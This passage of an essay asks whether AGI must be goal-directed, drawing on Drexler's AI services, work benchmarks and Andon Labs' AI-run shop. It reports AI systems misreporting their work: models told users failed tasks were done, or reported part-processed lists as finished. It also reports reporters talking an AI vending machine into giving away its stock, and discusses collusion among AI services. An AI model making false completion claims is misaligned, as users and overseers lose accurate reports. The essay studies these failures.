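Drexler's collection also includes services that find out what users want, select and configure other services, supply them with resources and monitor their work. He argues that each of these tasks is bounded too. The medicine example largely supports this. The company could instruct a conflict-resolving service to accept a loss of up to $4 million for each percentage point added to the chance of discovering serious harm. The larger trial adds 25 points, which justifies a loss of up to $100 million. It would lose $90 million in sales, so the service chooses it. Every Monday, another service could compare the work under way with what the law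 requires and what earlier launches needed, then order whatever was missing. A planning service could write a six-year schedule in an afternoon, so its task would be short even though the plan covers years.

Choosing the aim is harder to turn into a bounded task. A service could rank 50 diseases by number of patients, likely cost and strength of competition, but someone has to decide how much each factor counts. If a program then takes the top disease on the list, say migraine, whoever wrote the ranking formula chose the aim, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about migraine.

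Now suppose nobody intervenes for six years. A flood closes the factory, and the Monday service orders a search for another. The regulator asks an unexpected question, and a service runs a new analysis to answer it. The tablet eventually reaches pharmacies. The collection of services has pursued a long-term goal, although each service worked on a task lasting months at most.

To describe how this can happen, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, has split agency into four parts: having goals, knowing the current situation, being able to plan, and being able to carry out plans. People normally have all four, but separate systems could supply them. In the example, the company's brief contains the goal, the Monday service tracks the situation, the planning service plans, and the manufacturing and marketing services carry out the plans. *Modeling AGI Safety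 Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) similarly describes Drexler's services, with one supplying a model of the world, another planning, and a third making decisions.

The collection of services needn't have goals of its own. If the board replaces "launch the migraine tablet" with "close the project and look after the trial patients", the Monday service will start assigning different tasks. Each existing task has a deadline, so even a service that isn't told about the change will stop within nine months. An agent that held the whole project in one memory might obey the board just as readily, but its design wouldn't guarantee that it stopped.

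### Whether one integrated agent would do the work better

Every handover between services can lose information. For example, the service that designed a clinical trial might have a record that a clinic in Leeds would log its doses late, but the separate service that analyses the results might receive only the puzzling numbers. An agent that did both tasks would have the information needed to explain them. If such losses happened often enough, the services together would do worse than people at complicated jobs, and they would be a workable alternative to an agent only in theory.

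Drexler answers that specialists also have knowledge that an integrated system would lack. A car trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child running after a ball, but a component trained on people in many settings, including playgrounds, would have encountered this often. Engineers could use the same component in a car, a delivery robot or a security camera. He adds that a single agent would need the same abilities to analyse data, file applications and so on, so combining them in one system would hide the complexity without removing it. A client who disliked dealing with dozens of services could use another service as the single point of contact.

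Alexander raises three doubts about this. People handle some tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, by using common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Agents might also be easier to train than services, if the best method is to let a system learn by surviving in a simulated world. His last doubt is close to Gwern's claim that systems become more intelligent by choosing what to look at next.

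Drexler can accept much of this, since he allows that a service may need very broad knowledge and that human-like learning in an open-ended environment may be essential for general intelligence. He maintains that developers could still apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks, though he admits that this kind of training brings special risks. A nuclear planner with vast common sense can deliver its plan and stop. But if every service needs common sense about everything, the specialised parts begin to look like copies of one general system with different assignments. Drexler's case then depends much less on specialisation and much more on whether each system stays within the limits of its assignment.

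Alexander also expects pressure to build agents because they would be more effective, and says he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Drexler argues that agents would add little once services could supply anything people wanted, including bounded agents. That would follow if services could hand work to one another quickly and without losing information. Where they can't, Gwern's economic arguments for agents also apply to collections of services.

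### Whether the collection becomes an agent

Some AI safety researchers assumed that any group of very capable systems would act as one agent. Drexler calls the case for this extraordinarily weak, and notes that a group of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. Voting gives a simple illustration. Suppose three services rank three launch dates:

| Service | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason |
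|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Spring | Autumn | Next year | A rival tablet is coming |
| Manufacturing | Autumn | Next year | Spring | The factory isn't ready |
| Regulatory filing | Next year | Spring | Autumn | The rules change in summer and will be unclear for months |

Two of the three services prefer spring to autumn, two prefer autumn to next year, and two prefer next year to spring. Each service's preferences are transitive, but the majority's form a cycle, so the group has no preferred date and no utility function over the three dates can represent the majority's preferences.

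The example shows that a collection of goal-directed parts needn't be goal-directed as a whole, but also why a useful collection probably would be. A company whose services kept voting for a different date would never launch its tablet, so it would add a rule, such as letting the filing service decide. The collection would then have consistent preferences again. A collection meets a job-based definition of AGI only if it gets the work done, and the makers of such a collection will have removed most of its circular preferences.

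Ngo says that members who learned to cooperate could form a goal-directed whole, but that competition between them during training would undermine the group's unity. He also expects copies of one system to understand each other well and share many of their goals. Since a group of specialists could be far more of an agent than any member, it might be safer to use a few of them separately. The tablet company, for example, could buy only the data analysis service and leave the planning to its staff. Drexler sees the freedom to use services separately as a basic difference from a single agent, since a client can consult one service and then have a competing service check the answer.

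A group of AI services can have goals that nobody designed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between the dangerous abilities and the dangerous goals that appear only in a group. A service that predicts which doctors are short of money and a service that writes persuasive letters might be harmless separately, but together they could gain the ability to put improper pressure on doctors. A new goal could come from selection. If a company renews its contracts with whichever services bring in the most sales, after ten years it will mostly be using services that favour sales, even if none of them plans to increase sales and the board never chose that aim.

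Drexler expects tendencies like this and calls them tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. Software that earns money will generally survive and attract resources. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer a single will behind this, as it would be for an ecosystem or the world economy. The tablet company fits his description, since nothing in it compares plans for raising sales. But the tendency may continue after the people in charge change their instructions. If the board tells every service to put safety first but keeps renewing contracts based on sales, the services that raise sales will still be the ones that survive. The collection would then behave somewhat as if it had a goal of its own, and the board could correct it only by changing how it renewed contracts.

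Drexler makes a good case that unwanted goals wouldn't follow automatically from the abilities of a comprehensive collection of AI services. But he doesn't show that the collection would be free of such goals. As he acknowledges, no clear line separates agents from non-agents, and researchers still need to find out how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

People could also build an agent deliberately. Services that can build anything can build an agent that tries to make as much money as possible, and Drexler thinks somebody will probably create such an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes advanced security services would already exist by then and could contain it. Even if someone does build the agent, AI in his scenario can already do every kind of work by then, so AGI defined by the work it can do doesn't have to be an agent.

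### Drexler's forecast after language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023 Drexler reviewed his arguments and judged that his general account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well, though the technology had turned out very differently than he expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code.

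He argued that this generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles through further training or a written instruction. But he conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that a single general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services. He now thought that general agents might be easier to reach than he had supposed, and that their development seemed likely. He also conceded that language models have no goals of their own but readily play characters who do. A model that drafts a regulatory filing could also play a schemer if someone's instructions prompted it to.

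The change also affects his argument about collusion. In 2019 Drexler argued that many AI systems with different histories, information and objectives would find it difficult to conspire against their users. If the services are one language model with different instructions, they share most of their history, and Ngo's remark about copies applies to them. Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can make models more diverse through training and instructions, and needn't give them a shared memory or let them communicate. Those precautions would help, but developers have to choose them, whereas separately developed specialists would have been diverse anyway.

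By 2026 the division of labour looked much as Drexler had predicted. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, describes the current approach as a hierarchy of cooperating agents that divides complex tasks into simpler ones. The review surveys designs and does not measure how companies work, but people still set the priorities in OpenAI's research department, which fits Drexler's forecast about strategic choices.

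The parts are less like Drexler's services, however. Developers call them agents, and some can now work on tasks that would take a person a week. Such tasks leave far more room for unexpected methods, such as the attack on Hugging Face, than translating a sentence does.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) points to two early signs of a different arrangement: OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It describes a hypothetical agent that creates a temporary society of helpers when it meets a hard problem and dissolves the society afterwards. In this speculative arrangement, the services would still be bounded and temporary, as in Drexler's picture, but their client would be a lasting agent instead of a person.

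### Whether a collection counts as AGI

A collection of services can take Nilsson's employment test, because the test doesn't limit the number of machines. To score 100 per cent on a list of jobs that included the product director's, the collection would need services that could coordinate the others for years, and the collection as a whole could then pursue long-term goals. But it wouldn't need to contain a single agent that pursued them, or have goals that the company couldn't change. If the pass mark were lower, the director could keep her job and the machines could pass with only task-level goals.

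The collection with a human director could also meet the Charter's definition if each service is "highly autonomous" within its own task. OpenAI's later wording is singular, so the collection would have to count as one system. The case for counting the five services in the table as one system is weak while a person passes work between them. It is much stronger once the coordinating services choose the tasks, settle the conflicts and fill the gaps, but those services also make the collection a long-term agent.

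## GDPval and an AI-run shop: what tests of paid work require

In the migraine example, somebody had to choose the aim, settle conflicts between the services and notice what was missing. Researchers who test AI on paid work have to decide how much of this to leave to the system. Some describe a single task in full and supply every file it needs. Others give the system a bank account and tell it to make a profit. Making a profit for a year would be much better evidence that a system pursues long-term goals than completing the single task.

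### Single deliverables

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, consists of separate pieces of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often some files, and the report, spreadsheet, drawing or slides that a professional produced in response. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, although the longest take several weeks.

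For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with an AI system's, without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated 47.6 per cent of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. That was slightly below parity, which is above 50 per cent because ties count in the system's favour. If the experts called 10 per cent of comparisons between two equally good workers a tie, each worker would win or tie 55 per cent of the time. All the models in that comparison came out in 2025 or earlier, so current systems probably do better.

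A system could pass GDPval without any lasting goal, because Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context into the request and the system answers only once. It can't consult a client, and no later events can disrupt its plan. They acknowledge that people in real jobs often first have to work out what to do, and they found that models did worse when the request contained less context.

Suppose a convention planner's task is to turn a floor plan, a guest list and a budget into a schedule. An oracle or an accurate imitator of convention planners could write an excellent schedule and keep no memory of the convention afterwards. Even if the task took an expert three weeks, the AI system may not need to keep revising a plan for that long, because it gets all the information at once, whereas the expert may have changed her plan several times as information arrived. The judges see only the finished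 schedule, so they can't tell how the system chose what to put in it.

### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested larger pieces of work. They bought past projects from freelancers, added some from other sources, and kept 240, including computer games, product designs, architectural work and data analysis. The projects had cost $633 and taken people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than about 11.5 hours. Each AI system received the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six.

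That score and GDPval's 47.6 per cent appeared within about a month of each other, and neither includes partial credit for unfinished work. The gap between them may partly reflect systems losing their way on longer tasks, but the two collections also contain different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while their own index includes a lot of design, audio and video. A system that can't edit video will fail a video project whether the project takes two hours or forty. The judging also differed, because GDPval's judges chose which of two pieces of work they preferred, while the index's judges decided whether a client would pay for the work.

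Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people and projects whose results a client would have to wait for. Their example of the latter is search engine optimisation, which means changing a website so that it appears higher in search results. A freelancer who does this work changes the site, waits to see whether its position improves, and then changes it again. This is a small case of steering towards an outcome over weeks, and the index omits it because the evaluators couldn't judge it on delivery. The remaining projects need task-level goal pursuit at most. The client has already decided what to ask for, and the test doesn't cover finding clients, setting prices or choosing which work to accept.

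### Professional workflows with automatic marking

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 professionals for projects that had taken them days or weeks. They collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields and published results for about 150. One suitable task would be to put a running cheetah into a video of a race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Computer programs do nearly all the marking, and work often has to meet a condition before it can earn any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something.

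Sun and colleagues report two figures for each system. The full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it earned every mark, while the mean score also includes partial marks. OpenAI's Codex software running GPT-5.5 had the highest overall full-pass rate, 24.0 per cent, with these results on the three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Tasks | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
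| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

On the easiest level, the system's failed attempts earned about 43 per cent of the marks on average. Partial marks are useful for tracking progress, but a client can't build from a house plan with no stairs, so the full-pass rate is closer to what a job-based definition requires. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. The newest model in these results is Claude Fable 5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

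Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7. In about three-quarters of them, it misunderstood the task or chose a poor approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. For example, agents often improvised a script instead of using the software a professional would use. Forgetting the aim halfway through seems to have been a much smaller problem, but runs were limited to five hours, so the systems had less chance to forget than a person who spends two weeks on the same project. To pass, a system must pursue a goal within each task, often through many obstacles, but it doesn't need to pursue one beyond the task.

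Shepard and Salimans's *AutomationBench* (2026) tests office work that involves several programs at once. Their employer, Zapier, sells software that connects business applications. In an example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a firm has won a deal with Meridian Corp, and the AI system has to update the sales record and tell the right teams. Three customers have nearly identical names. The spreadsheet of exchange rates includes an outdated rate, and only the new one gives the correct value of $156,000. The system also has to find an email with the rules about which teams to tell. Those rules require it to tell a second team because there is an unresolved complaint at the customer's parent company. A program then checks six facts, including that three other teams received no notice, and the system fails if any is wrong.

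The private set contains 657 tasks of this sort across sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources. According to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*, the best system on 21 April 2026 was Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 9.9 per cent. By early December the leading systems' pass rates ranged from 43 per cent in human resources to 68 per cent in marketing and operations. The April score covers all six areas together, while the December scores are for separate areas, and Zapier may have changed some tasks since April. Even so, the lowest December score is more than four times the April score.

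Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced another ranking based on the same tasks. This ranking measures the share of objectives a system completes without breaking a rule. A system that gets five of the six facts about Meridian right can earn credit there but fails on Zapier's own leaderboard, so scores from the two rankings aren't comparable.

AutomationBench requires a little more goal pursuit than GDPval, because the system has to find out what the task involves without asking anyone. The system still works towards one assigned result, in at most 50 steps, and then stops.

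### Why a task score isn't a job score

Suppose a hotel manager's week consists of 20 tasks, all of which must succeed, and an AI system scores 95 per cent on a test of such tasks. If it succeeds at each task at that rate and the tasks are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The system would therefore fail at the job in almost two weeks out of three. It would need to succeed at each task about 99.7 per cent of the time to get through 95 per cent of weeks.

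Real tasks are rarely independent. If the booking software caused every failure by breaking down one week in twenty and ruining all that week's tasks, the system would succeed at each task 95 per cent of the time and also complete 95 per cent of weeks without a failure. Many jobs can also tolerate some failures, such as a dishwasher missing a fork.

The calculation also assumes that a failed task stays failed, whereas people spend much of their working lives noticing mistakes and correcting them. Let *q* be the share of failed tasks that the system notices and puts right in time. Its success rate on each task rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.05*q*, with a large effect on the week:

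| Failures noticed and repaired | Success on each task | All 20 tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 28% | 96.4% | 48% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

The 28 per cent in the table comes from Zapier's account of why scores were low. In one analysis, Claude Opus told the user that the task was done in 72 per cent of the cases where it had failed, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 91 per cent for Gemini. If Opus noticed only the other 28 per cent of its failures and could repair them all, it would still get through fewer than half of the weeks. The 28 per cent probably understates how often Opus notices mistakes, because those it caught and fixed during a task never became failures. Zapier adds that models often give up when a first search finds nothing, or process part of a list and then report as though they had finished it.

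In an experiment with GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work rigorously, including by viewing its files as images. It then did so 97 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent, and the experts' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points. But 64 per cent of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86 per cent, so a system can inspect a slide and still fail to notice or fix its errors.

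To repair a failure, a system has to notice that its result doesn't match the task's purpose and persist until it does. Soares calls this behaviour wanting. Within one task, it is only pursuit of that task's goal, and a few lines in the prompt were enough to produce more of it in the GDPval experiment.

But some mistakes come to light only later. Suppose the hotel's AI system orders 400 chairs in March for a banquet in May, and in April the client mentions that she has invited 500 people. The session in which the system placed the order ended weeks ago. Somebody or something still has to keep track of what the chairs were for and connect the client's remark with the order. That could be a person, a file of notes or one of Drexler's coordinating services. As at the ferry company, the arrangement as a whole then has to pursue a long-term goal.

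### A simulated vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the start-up Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure whether AI systems can stay on course for a long time. They were following a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that long-term coherence might be what language models lacked to become digital co-workers. In their simulation, a language model runs a vending machine, managing its money and stock. Every step is easy, yet performance often got worse as a run went on. This decline is much better evidence of losing track than a failure on *Agents' Last Exam*, because the systems had the skill for each step.

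A later version lasts for a simulated year, and in another version several AI systems compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) describes similar tests in which systems run a supermarket or an online shop and are judged mainly by their financial results. It points out that it is hard to tell from the final result why a system did well or badly. Some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

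In a calm market, a fixed rule might earn good profits for a year without pursuing a long-term goal, even though a poor order in March can leave the machine empty in April. A program that ordered forty cans whenever fewer than ten were left, and charged twice what they cost, could make money all year without comparing any plans. The test requires pursuing a goal only if things happen that no simple rule covers, such as a supplier closing or a rival halving its prices. Such surprises are more likely when several systems compete.

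The choice of systems tested also limits what we can learn. Backlund and Petersson test language models working as agents, and Sun and colleagues designed their exam for agents that can operate a computer. Neither test includes a system built to do the work without being an agent, such as Bengio's Predictor. Such a system might make a profit even if every agent lost money, and success by every agent wouldn't prove that only an agent could succeed. The results describe current systems, so they can't settle whether AGI must be goal-directed.

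### Real vending machines and a real shop

Andon Labs soon moved on to real businesses. In Project Vend, it worked with Anthropic to put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an AI agent running the business entirely by itself. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters later talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock, and its business went bankrupt.

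In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to turn a profit. Luna found painters, advertised for staff, interviewed the applicants and chose to sell books, candles, games and art. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

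The founders were right. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 and says running the AI cost about the same. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. The revenue etailment reports works out to roughly $130 a day.

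The shop's full loss is probably larger than the fall in its bank balance. The shop took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $38,814, so it spent about $58,800 from the account. Five months' rent and the AI bill would account for $57,500 of that. The remaining $1,300 couldn't have paid for five months of stock and wages, so Andon Labs is probably meeting some of the costs from elsewhere.

It is harder to say how much of the loss was Luna's fault. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs has no identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna also does only part of the manager's job. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, monitors Luna's behaviour with separate software, and has stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. One of the clerks, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI worked through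 a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

### Lack of skill, forgetting or a different goal

An AI manager that makes a costly mistake may lack a skill, have lost track of the aim, or be pursuing a different aim. One way to tell is to look at what corrects the mistake. A reminder should help a manager that has forgotten something, but not one that never knew how to do the work. If the manager has the skill and has been reminded but still doesn't act, it may be pursuing a different aim.

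Some of the mistakes came from lack of skill. At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs also runs, the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), when the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Mona was persistent in both cases, trying another method when the first one failed, but it didn't know enough about food.

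Luna's prices may be a similar case. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. High prices raise profit only if customers will pay them, so Luna seems to have been pursuing its assigned goal but misjudging the market. Its repeated orders of candles are harder to classify, because it may have misjudged demand or lost track of how many it had.

The clearest case of forgetting concerns an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten it. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which the company's human staff reviewed and carried out. Luna's response suggests that it could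 do this part of the job but had lost track of its own rule. This isn't a clean test, though, because asking whether an employee is still a good fit strongly hints that they may not be.

Forgetting explains Luna's later behaviour less well. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an employee who said in July that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded no issue. The shop's records show 27 late arrivals that led to no warning. Luna may have forgotten the policy again, or it may have been trying to please the staff at the shop's expense. Petersson mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money, so Luna's leniency may cost the shop money.

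Kindness to staff needn't be a separate goal, however, since a decent employer accepts some cost to treat people well. Luna's behavior would be better evidence of a different goal if it looked for ways to please its employees without being asked, such as closing early on sunny afternoons. Nearly all the reported examples are replies to messages, and a language model that has learned to give agreeable answers would tend to be lenient in those anyway.

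The AI running the vending machine that gave away its stock raises similar doubts. If the reporters convinced it of something false, such as that the owner had ordered a giveaway, it was pursuing the right goal with bad information. But if it understood that the gifts would ruin the business and agreed because the customers wanted them, it was serving the customers instead. Both explanations fit the bankruptcy. One could learn more by telling a system accurately what a gift would cost, then having customers plead for one without giving false reasons.

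### What outlasted Luna's models

A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, connects everyday work with the three-year lease. It mentions choosing stock, setting prices and building relationships with suppliers, and warns that without skill at these the business "fails fast". A long-term agent needs to make this kind of link between today's task and a distant outcome. But a language model can write sensibly about a three-year aim without keeping to it, and the forgotten attendance policy is a reason to judge Luna more by what it does than by what it writes.

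Luna isn't a single model either. Andon Labs started it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has since run it on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Each new model took over the same shop and the same instruction to make a profit. That aim has lasted longer than any one model has run the shop, because it is in the instructions given to the models, like the workshop's order for 200 chairs.

Leniency towards staff is a better candidate for a goal of the models' own, because the instruction to make a profit didn't call for it and it continued after a change of model. All three models come from Anthropic, so a shared tendency could easily have come from their training. Andon Labs could test this by instructing Luna to enforce the attendance policy, showing it the policy every morning to rule out forgetting, and watching how it treated the next late employee.
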